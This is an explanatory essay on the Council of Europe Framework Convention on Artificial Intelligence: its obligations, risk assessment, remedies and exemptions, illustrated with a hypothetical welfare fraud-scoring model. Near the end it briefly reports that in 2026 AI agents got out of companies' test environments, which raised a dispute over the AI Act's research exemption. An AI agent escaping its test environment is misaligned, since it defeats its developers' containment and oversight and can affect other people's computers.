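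Two comparable treaties met similar levels of opposition. Parliament also consented in 2026 to a Council of Europe convention on environmental crime, by 499 votes to 99 with 69 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Protection of the environment through criminal law*. The vote on the UN convention on cybercrime was 497 to 91, with 46 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Excluding abstentions, support was 83% and 85% respectively, compared with 82% for the AI Convention. These totals suggest that AI as a subject attracted little additional opposition, though they do not show whether the same members voted against all three treaties.

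## What the Convention requires of governments

The Convention obliges governments to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets them make most of the decisions about how to do this. Suppose a public welfare agency trains a model on past fraud investigations and uses it to score new benefit claims, and caseworkers examine the claims with the highest scores. An honest claimant receives a high score, and the agency wrongly refuses the benefit.

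The EU's Official Journal carries the treaty as OJ L, 2026/1081. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reproduces the treaty and the explanatory report that the Council of Europe issued with it. The report supplies most of the detail but is not an authoritative interpretation. There is little other evidence of what the drafters meant, because governments negotiated in confidence. The Lund University legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova reconstructed the negotiations from the drafts that the Council of Europe published, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She asked about the remaining preparatory documents and learned that they were not public.

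### What a framework convention is

In December 2020 CAHAI, the committee studying whether an AI treaty was feasible, compared an ordinary convention with a framework convention. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and may give rights to individuals or companies. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable room to decide how to apply them. CAHAI saw advantages in a framework convention because more states would be willing to join one, and because detailed obligations might be premature and could obstruct innovation.

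The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone considers their views. The AI Convention contains no such right. Most of its duties begin with "Each Party shall", and people benefit from them through the national law or practice that carries them out. The refused claimant would normally have to rely on national law or an existing human rights treaty.

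Under Article 1, states must "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws are enough if they give effect to the Convention. According to the explanatory report, measures can also be non-binding guidance, internal procedures or court rulings. A government could try to cover the fraud model with its general law on administrative procedure, its data protection law and a circular to welfare offices.

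Because the measures must match the risk, a model that can cause people to lose their income needs stronger safeguards than one that sorts the agency's mail. But the treaty does not list high-risk or prohibited systems, and each state judges for itself how serious a risk is. The first draft, published in June 2022, set three levels of risk and would have banned some systems outright. Stoyanova found that the negotiators had dropped these levels by the next draft, dated January 2023.

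### Which systems and activities count

The drafters took the definition of an AI system in Article 2 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised it in November 2023, because they wanted international instruments to use the same terms. The key requirement is that the system "infers", and the explanatory report contrasts AI with simpler software that carries out rules written entirely by people. The agency's model is an AI system because it infers from old cases what a fraudulent claim looks like. A program that flags every claim above a sum chosen by officials probably is not, though it could treat the same claimant just as unfairly. States may make the definition more precise in their own law but may not narrow it.

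The treaty applies to activities throughout the "lifecycle" of a system, a term it does not define. The drafters give eight examples:

- planning and design;
- collecting and processing data;
- developing the system, including adapting an existing model;
- testing and validation;
- supply;
- deployment;
- operation and monitoring;
- retirement.

These steps need not happen in order, and they may start again when a system changes substantially. The state's duties therefore cover the agency's choice of old case files, the refusal letter, and any later retraining of the model. Because the agency is a public authority, the treaty fully covers it even if a contractor runs the model on its behalf.

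### Human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law

Article 4 requires each state to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its obligations to protect human rights under international and domestic law. The drafters expect each state to check that its existing protections still work when AI is involved, and they did not intend to create new human rights. In the welfare case, existing protections include those for privacy, equality, social security and access to a court. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking its international obligations.

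The explanatory report calls this "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means", so a state may choose its methods as long as the outcome conforms to human rights law. Stoyanova finds the phrase confusing. If the required result is that no harm occurs, no state could achieve it, and harm alone does not breach human rights law. A breach also depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to act. If the required result is only that the state regulates AI, the phrase explains little, because the state still chooses how. She infers that the drafters were uncertain or could not agree on how demanding the obligations should be.

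One wrongful refusal of a claim would probably not prove that the state had broken Article 4. A government that knew the model regularly misjudged a particular group and did nothing would be much harder to defend.

Article 5 covers democracy and the rule of law. States must adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The drafters mention cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against disinformation. They left existing standards on freedom of expression unchanged, including those on political advertising. The treaty therefore requires governments to make an effort against the threats to elections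 that worried Cepeda and Cunha, but does not prescribe any particular rule. Access to justice is the part relevant to the claimant, because the use of a model must not prevent a court from reviewing the refusal.

### The principles in Articles 6 to 13

Article 6 requires states to apply common principles in a way that suits their legal systems. The drafters kept the principles general so that they would fit many situations.

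Article 7 protects human dignity and individual autonomy. According to the explanatory report, AI activities should not reduce people to "mere data points", and people should have control over the use and effects of AI in their lives. In 2020, CAHAI went further and proposed that people should in principle be able to refuse to deal with an AI system, or to be subject to its decisions, when the effect on their lives could be significant. The final treaty does not include this right to refuse, but Stoyanova argues that Article 7 could still help courts recognise one in certain contexts.

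Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, adapted to the context and the risks. This includes ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as labels or watermarks. The drafters distinguish between explaining why a system produced a particular output and understanding how it works in general. For a sensitive decision, they suggest listing the factors the system used. They accept that a full explanation may be technically impossible and that states must weigh openness against privacy, trade secrets and security. If a welfare agency objects that publishing the factors would help people cheat, the state may take that into account, but it may not change the underlying human rights law.

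Article 9 requires states to ensure that someone is accountable for harm caused by AI systems. The drafters want actions and decisions to be traceable to particular people or organisations. A state could achieve this through administrative appeals, civil or criminal liability, or specific duties for operators. It must prevent cases where an agency blames its software supplier, the supplier blames the caseworker, and a claimant can hold nobody responsible.

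Article 10 requires states to respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination under existing law. It also commits them to measures aimed at overcoming inequalities, which the drafters understand to include structural and historical ones. The drafters list several sources of bias, including developers' prejudices, unrepresentative data and people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. The fraud model could easily suffer from unrepresentative data. If investigators used to concentrate on one district, the old files will show more detected fraud there even if people elsewhere cheated just as often.

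Article 11 protects privacy and personal data, largely by referring to applicable laws and standards. The drafters did not intend the article to require any particular form of regulation. Data protection law will therefore mainly determine whether the agency may combine benefit claims with tax or housing records.

Article 12 requires states to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, for instance through requirements on quality and security. The explanatory report gives technical standards a large role. Critics object that standards bodies are often private and unelected. Stoyanova argues that compliance with a standard should create only a presumption of reliability, which others must be able to challenge with access to the relevant information.

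Article 13, on safe innovation, calls on states to allow controlled environments (often called regulatory sandboxes) where developers can test AI under official supervision. The agency might test its model on old claims in a sandbox before the model affects anyone's income.

### How the wording changes the duty

The strength of an obligation depends heavily on a few words. The right-hand column gives the ordinary meaning of the text, not a court's interpretation.

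| Wording | Subject | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights (Article 15(1)) | Safeguards that are available and effective |
| "measures to ensure" | Human rights, transparency, accountability, privacy and remedies (Articles 4, 8, 9, 11 and 14) | New or existing measures capable of achieving the aim |
| "measures that seek to ensure" | Democratic institutions, and the response to adverse impacts (Articles 5(1) and 16(3)) | A genuine effort; a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach |
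| "shall seek to ensure", with "as appropriate" | Notice that a person is dealing with AI, and public consultation (Articles 15(2) and 19) | An effort in situations where the state considers it suitable |
| "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Reliability (Article 12) | Suitable encouragement, with no fixed level of reliability |
| "shall assess the need for" | Bans and moratoria (Article 16(4)) | An assessment, with no duty to impose a ban |
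| "is called upon to enable" | Controlled test environments (Article 13) | Little more than consideration of a recommendation |

When the Convention qualifies a duty with "as appropriate", a government would still need a plausible reason for leaving a safeguard out, because states must carry out treaties in good faith. But the government is the first to judge what is appropriate, and the phrase gives an affected person weaker grounds for challenging that judgement.

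### Before the agency uses the model

Article 16, which contains the treaty's most detailed duties, requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of the context, the intended use, and the severity and probability of harm. They must apply repeatedly throughout an AI system's lifecycle and include monitoring and documentation. Considering the views of the people whose rights are at stake is required only "where appropriate", as is testing a system before its first use or after a significant change.

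The state must therefore make sure that someone identifies the danger of false accusations and lost income before the agency starts using the fraud model, and keeps a record of it. It may require the agency to do this, sort systems into risk categories by law, or do both. It could in theory decide that testing was not appropriate, but that would be hard to defend for a model that can deprive people of money for food and rent. Testing may include giving independent auditors access to the system.

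The June 2022 draft would have required more of the agency. It allowed AI in the public sector only with an appropriate legal basis and after careful consideration of whether its use was necessary and proportionate. Stoyanova reads this as assuming that any use of AI by public authorities interferes with human rights. The next draft covered only systems "substantially informing" decisions, and the negotiators removed the provision in July 2023. The agency may still have to meet these conditions under other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

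Article 16 also requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Rotenberg, who took part in drafting the Convention, writes that it "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems". The obligation is weaker than that, because each state decides which uses are incompatible and may choose a measure short of a ban. On a literal reading, a government that considers fraud scoring compatible does not have to assess whether such measures are needed. The drafters regarded bans as a measure for unacceptable risks, to be considered after looking for ways to reduce those risks. They also wanted states to review bans and lift them if conditions changed.

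### HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks

The treaty does not specify how the agency should carry out a risk assessment, but the Council of Europe offers a method called HUDERIA for working out how an AI system might harm people's rights, democratic institutions or the rule of law. It grew out of *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, submitted in September 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and more detailed materials a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* reports that the organisation also launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform in June 2025.

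The method is voluntary. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as guidance without legal effect and rules out using it to interpret the Convention. Following the method does not guarantee that an agency complies with Article 16, and an agency that uses another method may still comply.

The method has four elements, which users may adapt, reorder or use separately:

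1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The agency describes the model, looks for risk factors, maps possible effects on rights and decides how much further assessment the model needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It identifies the people affected, considers the blind spots of its own team, sets objectives, chooses a method of consultation and carries it out.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It examines how each harm could occur and rates it in more depth.
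4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to deal with the harms, who is responsible and, where appropriate, how people can obtain a remedy.

COBRA covers risk factors in the setting where the agency will use the model and in the model's design, development and deployment. The supporting materials mention welfare several times. One of their examples of a tool that significantly affects vulnerable people is a risk assessment that social workers use to decide on access to benefits. They also warn that mistakes in deciding eligibility, or in identifying benefits paid in error, can have severe consequences.

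The agency then rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale means how serious the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects and for how long. Correcting an error may not reverse its effects, since a refused claimant may recover the missing payments but not a home lost in the meantime. HUDERIA does not prescribe a formula for combining the ratings, so two agencies could both follow the method and reach different conclusions about the same model.

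The "zero questions" in COBRA concern whether to use AI at all. The agency considers whether existing methods would work better, whether its data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups and whether it has the staff to manage the risks. It may decide at this stage to abandon the model. If it continues, the mitigation plan puts avoiding harm first, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their previous position and, last, compensating them.

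The agency should repeat the assessment when circumstances change, for example after a reform of benefit rules makes the old training data misleading. The April 2026 edition still lacked parts of the method. The Council of Europe had not yet produced the detailed materials on stakeholder engagement, so the guidance was least developed on how to consult people such as benefit claimants.

### While the model is in use

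The duty to manage risks continues after launch. Article 16 requires states to include monitoring in their risk-management measures and to adopt or maintain measures that seek to address adverse impacts adequately. If complaints show that an agency's model wrongly flags people with irregular incomes, the agency should not be able to rely indefinitely on its pre-launch assessment.

Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards, in accordance with existing law, where an AI system "significantly impacts upon" human rights. The explanatory report, though not the treaty text, gives human review as an example of a safeguard, either before or after a decision takes effect. Where appropriate, the reviewer should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should respond to human control. A caseworker who has a minute for each file and approves nearly every flag would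 hardly provide such a safeguard. The HUDERIA materials call this danger "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises a task that the machine largely performs.

States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. The drafters had in mind, for example, chatbots on government websites. They did not intend the duty to apply where the use of AI is obvious or where telling people would defeat the purpose of using it, as it might in law enforcement.

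This provision may not help the benefit claimant, because someone who fills in a form and receives a letter has arguably never interacted with the fraud model. As late as July 2023, the draft gave people a right to know that they were interacting with AI and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead, but the final text contains neither. Stoyanova points out that people cannot challenge a system they do not know about.

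### After a wrongful refusal

Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require them and consistent with their legal systems. For a system that could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented and given to the bodies entitled to see it. Affected people receive the information "where appropriate and applicable". It must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

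The information would have to explain the reasons well enough for the claimant to respond to them, for example that the model treated two similar names as one person. A letter stating only that the claim failed a check should not be enough. A remedy must be able to correct the situation directly. National law would determine whether this meant a new decision, payment of the missing benefit, compensation or some combination.

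The claimant's case must meet two thresholds. It must involve a system with a potentially significant effect on human rights, which is likely where the system affects a basic income, and the model must have at least substantially informed the refusal. The agency might reply that the model only selected the file and that a caseworker made the decision independently. The treaty lets each state define "substantially informed", within the limits of human rights law. A narrow definition would exclude many cases in which an official signs the decision but the score has determined who comes under suspicion.

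Stoyanova criticises these thresholds for creating two tiers of harm, normal and significant. Human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences too, although serious ones may call for stronger procedures. Article 21 addresses part of her criticism because it prevents the Convention from limiting existing rights, so people with smaller grievances keep any remedy that other law provides. But the thresholds restrict their access to what the treaty adds, such as information about the system, which they may need just as much.

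### Children, disabled people and the public

Articles 17 to 20 affect how states carry out their other duties. States must apply the treaty without discrimination and take "due account" of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and disabled people. The fraud model could wrongly flag frequent changes in a disabled person's care arrangements as a sign of deception, and the state's measures should allow for this. The drafters also considered existing treaties against the sexual exploitation of children because AI could make such abuse easier.

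Governments must seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation, as appropriate, for example through surveys, hearings or citizens' juries. A government could consult on fraud scoring in general without asking claimants about this particular model. Governments must also promote digital skills among the whole population, including specialist skills for people who manage AI risks. Caseworkers who rely on the fraud scores would be obvious candidates for training in what they can and cannot infer from them.

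### Whether the treaty adds anything to human rights law

The treaty's own documents give good support to the charge that it adds little. The drafters said they did not intend to create human rights or human rights obligations, and many articles refer back to laws that states must already obey. The US State Department, as Rotenberg quotes it, welcomed the Convention as an "affirmation of the relevance of existing human rights obligations". Human rights law also applied to welfare algorithms before the treaty existed. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, violated the right to respect for private life.

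Stoyanova tests the Convention against the gaps that CAHAI identified in 2020. One was that existing human rights are too general to make clear what they require of AI. She concludes that Article 4 does not solve this, since it only refers back to those rights. The early drafts included specific rights to see relevant records and obtain human review, but the negotiators removed them in July 2023. The final text also switches between "violations" of human rights, "adverse impacts" on them and the "potential to interfere" with them without explaining the differences. This makes it harder to establish how direct the link between a model and a harm must be.

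She is more positive about the Convention's effect on a second gap, the lack of legal principles specific to AI. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. At the time of her article, it had not yet ruled on harm that an AI system might have caused, so the AI Convention's principles could influence the first judgments, for example on how much a welfare agency must explain. This is plausible, but it depends on cases reaching the Court and on judges finding such general principles useful.

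She also does not accept that the treaty must be weaker than the AI Act because it lacks risk categories. A system used in a sensitive field can fall outside the Act's high-risk category if, for instance, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", a phrase whose meaning is open to dispute. The Convention does not first sort systems in this way, but its remedies raise a similar dispute about which effects are "significant".

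The treaty adds procedural duties to human rights law. Human rights cases usually begin after someone has suffered harm and found out enough to complain. Articles 14 and 16 require states to have arrangements for assessing risks, keeping records and monitoring systems even if nobody has complained. The explanatory report states that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations, but it also describes some of the duties on remedies as "specific new obligations". The two statements are compatible if the new duties serve existing rights. For example, a claimant already had a right to a fair decision, and the treaty makes it more likely that records exist to show why a decision was wrong.

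How much the Convention changes depends on a country's existing law. A state that already requires risk assessments, records and explanations can "maintain" those measures and do little else. A state with general human rights guarantees but no such procedures would have to introduce them in some form, and its welfare claimants would have more to gain.

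## How far the Convention covers companies, national security and research

The welfare agency in the fraud example falls fully under the Convention because it is a public body. A private bank that scores loan applicants with a similar model may not, depending on what its government has declared under Article 3. The article also lets governments leave out national security, and it excludes national defence and some research. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) described Article 3 as the most disputed provision of the negotiations. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, attended several of the plenary meetings but had no access to the drafting group.

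The whole article applies only to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A program that predicts when a town hall's lifts need repair would probably fall outside the treaty, whoever runs it.

### Public authorities and their contractors

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) defines a public authority as any public-law body at any level, from a town council to a supranational organisation. The treaty should therefore cover the EU's institutions and agencies once the EU is a party. The definition also includes private persons when they exercise official powers.

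The drafters wanted to cover companies that work under contract with an authority, private providers of public services, and public procurement. A government therefore cannot escape the treaty by outsourcing its fraud-detection model. Stoyanova points out that general international law similarly attributes a private body's conduct to the state if that body exercises governmental authority, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

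She expects disputes over what acting "on behalf" of an authority means, because there is no settled list of public functions. Another difficult case is a general-purpose model that a company trained for the whole market and later sold to a welfare agency. The treaty covers the agency's use of the model, but the company hardly trained it on the agency's behalf. The training would then fall under the looser rule for other companies, even though a flaw in the training could cause a claimant to lose their benefit.

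### The choice that governments make about other companies

For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. A party can do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's substantive duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

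A party that chooses other measures still has a binding obligation. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, it must adopt or keep measures of some kind to address a risk, not just acknowledge it. But it need not pass new laws, and the measures may be voluntary, so a government could try to rely on a code of conduct for banks. It may not use this freedom to cut back its existing human rights obligations. It also cannot use a reservation to exclude companies altogether, because the only reservation the treaty allows concerns federal states.

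Stoyanova finds it hard to say how the two options differ, since the explanatory report lets governments use non-legislative measures under either. The main difference is probably what critics can hold a government to. If it has promised to apply Chapters II to VI to banks, they can ask whether someone refused a loan has somewhere to complain and whether anyone documented the lending model's risks, because Articles 14 and 16 call for both. They have to argue from the treaty's general aims if the government has promised only "other appropriate measures".

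The Dutch government's treaty database records declarations on private actors from three signatories.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice | Private activities mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, at signature | Applies Chapters II to VI | Activities of private actors, without qualification |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, at signature | Takes other appropriate measures | All those not covered by Article 3(1)(a) |
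| EU | 15 May 2026, at ratification | Applies Chapters II to VI through the AI Act | Placing AI systems on the market, making them available and using them in the EU |

Norway's declaration is the broadest. It is a single sentence and does not indicate which laws will implement it. Ukraine's largely repeats the treaty's wording and names no law, code or supervisory body, so other governments can see which option Ukraine has chosen but not what Ukraine will do.

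The EU chose the same option as Norway and named its instrument, but its wording is narrower. The Convention covers the whole life of a system, including design, development and testing, whereas the EU's declaration mentions only supply and use within the EU. The declaration therefore does not cover a company that develops a system in Europe without releasing or using it there, or one that builds a system solely for customers elsewhere. It adds that other EU law "may also apply", which could fill part of the gap. Article 3(1)(b) contains no such limits, so the EU arguably still has to address risks from the activities its declaration leaves out.

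Governments may change their declarations at any time. If a government had not applied the treaty's duties to companies, the drafters expected it to develop its approach as its regulation of the private sector evolved. The text does not prevent a government that has applied those duties to companies from later stopping.

### How the negotiators reached the compromise on companies

The early drafts treated the public and private sectors alike. Stoyanova found that the versions of June 2022 and January 2023 addressed AI "providers" and "users" directly, whether they were public or private. The draft of July 2023 dropped these terms. Five months later the governments had still not agreed, and the December 2023 draft set out three options:

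- **Option A** applied the treaty to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Option B** applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and required governments to take "appropriate steps" regarding private entities.
- **Option C** covered everyone in principle but let governments address the risks from private entities "progressively".

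The drafts do not show which governments wanted which option. The fullest account is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the research project ENSURED. Hoxtell, of the Global Public Policy Institute, used documents, press reports and seven interviews from July and August 2025 to assess the treaty's robustness, effectiveness and democratic quality. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, an AI expert, and one representative each of the European Commission, civil society and the private sector. Seven anonymous interviews given more than a year after the talks ended are weak evidence of motives, but the interviewees came from different sides of the negotiations.

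According to Hoxtell, the United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector and its contractors. Its reasons were largely domestic. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. American negotiators did not want a treaty to get ahead of policy at home. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

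These countries favoured an "opt-in" model, in which the treaty would cover companies only if a party chose to include them. The European Commission wanted an "opt-out" model, which would cover companies unless a party chose to exempt them. It argued that AI could threaten human rights whether a public body or a company used it, and that a treaty for the public sector alone would be too limited. The opt-out model was also closer to the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating.

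Either model would have allowed the United States to leave its companies out of the treaty. The models differed in a government's obligations if it took no action, and in which governments had to announce their choice. Under an opt-out, the United States would have had to make the awkward public announcement that it was exempting companies from a human rights treaty. According to Hoxtell, the final text allowed it to sign without doing so.

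The Commission's resistance was also limited because it and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious text because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. Companies said little, since American firms did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them and firms in the EU already faced the AI Act. Hoxtell notes that private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared.

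Just before the last plenary meeting in March 2024, the negotiators received new proposals for an opt-out, one with strict conditions. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted a conditional opt-out. Instead, the drafting group, which was open only to potential parties, produced the present wording at the end. She complained that the plenary had no time to analyse or debate it properly.

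Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won and that this will probably make the treaty less effective. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the first goes too far, as does the claim in one passage of the study that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications. Under a true opt-in, a government that did not opt in would have no obligations concerning companies, but Article 3(1)(b) obliges every party to address the risks companies create. Ævarsdóttir's description of the system as "à la carte" is more accurate.

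Hoxtell also credits the Commission's resistance with bringing government contractors into the treaty, but reports in the same study that the United States accepted their inclusion from the outset. The Commission had clearer success in securing the general duty to address private-sector risks and the requirement that parties declare how they will do so. The same compromise also requires parties to report on what they do about companies.

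### Objections to the rule on companies

Before the treaty was final, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. In its opinion of 18 April, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly called this "a significant loophole" because private entities develop and use many AI systems. The vote was 66 to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, so a little over a fifth of the Assembly's members took part.

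The Assembly argued that a system of individual declarations makes the treaty's obligations hard to predict. It also said this system conflicts with the principle, established in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, that states must protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. This second argument is weaker for the Council of Europe's members, because they remain bound by that case law whatever they declare, and Article 3(1)(b) forbids them to use the Convention to limit it. The argument is stronger for countries such as the United States and Japan, which are outside the Court's jurisdiction.

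The Assembly did not propose rewording this paragraph, because Ævarsdóttir considered reopening the deal unrealistic. Instead, it called on all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty's duties in full to private actors when they ratified. Norway's declaration already meets that request. Ukraine, also a member, chose the other option a year after the Assembly's vote, though it can still change its declaration.

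The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had representatives in the EU's negotiating delegation but also criticised the draft publicly. In a statement of 11 March 2024, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, it warned that covering only public authorities and those acting for them would contradict the treaty's purpose, since governments had asked for an instrument that applied across all sectors. It also feared that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently, and it wanted unacceptable uses banned outright. Its criticism of the scope applies only partly to the final text, which the negotiators settled a few days later, because that text does impose a duty regarding companies.

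In an open letter that month, civil society groups wrote that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected that governments could now address private-sector risks with non-binding rules. In another letter, to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, signatories argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with US law, the United States should seek an exception for itself and let other countries keep their safeguards.

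The usual reply is that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer countries. Hoxtell accepts this and names the United States as the main country that signed because of the treaty's flexibility. The Dutch government's treaty database lists five signatories from outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of them had ratified the treaty, and neither had the United Kingdom. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify it under President Trump.

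So far the concession has brought in signatures, but none of the governments that asked for it is bound by the Convention. It could still be worthwhile if Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom ratifies. People in the EU lose little protection, since the AI Act applies to companies anyway, but people lose more in countries that have no comparable law and choose "other appropriate measures".

### National security and defence

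Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests. A government may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the Convention, using wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The drafters added in the explanatory report that international law still covers military uses of AI.

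The national security exemption comes with the "understanding" that governments act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respect their democratic institutions and processes. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a security measure that interferes with human rights must have a legal basis and respect the essence of those rights. Where the relevant human rights treaties require it, the measure must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

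The national security exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, whoever carries it out, so it can cover a company that builds a surveillance tool for an intelligence service. The Convention still applies to ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. It also applies to dual-use systems, which have both security and other uses, to the extent that their intended uses are unrelated to national security. For example, the Convention applies when the police use facial recognition to find a burglar, but it need not apply when an intelligence service uses the same software to follow a suspected spy. The Convention does not define national security, so each government makes the first judgement about borderline cases.

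The national security exemption became broader in the last months of the talks. One option in the December 2023 draft exempted the use of AI "to protect essential national security interests", but only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential", covers activities merely "related to" protection, and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, a government that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption. The final wording leaves it unclear whether the treaty would apply to an unlawful surveillance programme, or whether the programme would only breach the other laws that apply to it.

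The United States and the EU swapped roles on national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU's member states regard national security as their own responsibility under the EU treaties and had insisted on a broad exemption in the AI Act. The Council of the EU gave the Commission no mandate to include national security, and the United States eventually gave way. Hoxtell's evidence for the American reasoning is slight, but the account of the Commission's mandate comes from a Commission representative.

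The EU has kept to this position since. In a recital to its decision to conclude the Convention, the Council of the European Union told the Commission not to discuss or take positions on AI activities related to national security in the Conference of the Parties. The recital describes these activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". That overstates the exemption, because the relevant article only releases governments from the duty to apply the Convention to such activities.

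Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on companies but not on a full exemption for national security. The European Convention on Human Rights already applies to security measures and allows governments to restrict many rights if the restrictions are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Convention 108+ also covers the use of personal data for national security, with exceptions. She saw no reason for an AI treaty to be more lenient. She also objected that governments have to report on their approach to companies but not on their use of this exemption.

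The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe followed her advice and proposed two changes. The first would have let a party restrict the treaty's application only where an AI activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. The second would have deleted the separate paragraph on defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention a month later without either change.

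Human rights law still binds the security services, which is the best defence of the exemption, but the exemption removes the safeguards that the Convention adds to that law, such as risk assessments, records and information for the people affected. These safeguards would be especially useful in secret programmes, whose targets rarely learn enough to bring a case. Some would be difficult to reconcile with secrecy, but the treaty already requires governments to inform affected people only "where appropriate", so it could have accommodated intelligence work without a general exemption.

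### Research and systems not yet in use

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities are done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A bank's work on a credit model falls outside the treaty if it uses only invented data, but if the bank tries the model on real applicants and lets the scores influence who receives a loan, the treaty covers the test even though the bank has not yet adopted the system.

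The exclusion also ends once a system reaches users. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the system's design and development must then in principle comply with the Convention too. The bank could not excuse biased training data by saying it chose the data during research. Research that stays outside the treaty must still respect human rights law, domestic law and the professional standards of science. Governments must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks found in research.

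Research caused less conflict than companies or national security. Hoxtell reports that civil society groups wanted obligations from the earliest stages, and some called for compulsory impact assessments at the design stage. Governments feared that detailed rules would hold back innovation and argued that the danger to people arises when someone uses a system. Amnesty International later urged the Assembly to reject "blanket exemptions" for research, security and defence. That description fits the defence exemption better than the research exemption, which does not cover risky tests. Unlike two of the options from December 2023, the final text also does not exempt research on systems that are already available.

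The treaty does not define "made available for use". The explanatory report lists making a system available and deploying it as separate stages, but does not settle whether a company that uses an unreleased model for its own work has made it available. Companies can run such models internally for months, so a good deal of activity could fall inside or outside the treaty depending on the answer.

A similar question arose under the AI Act in 2026. After AI agents got out of companies' test environments, there was a dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covered such tests.

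Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company could argue that it planned a closed test and never meant to try the agent in the real world. The opposing argument is that a test has left the simulated environment once the agent acts on other people's computers. The exemption might also not apply if the company had already released the model.

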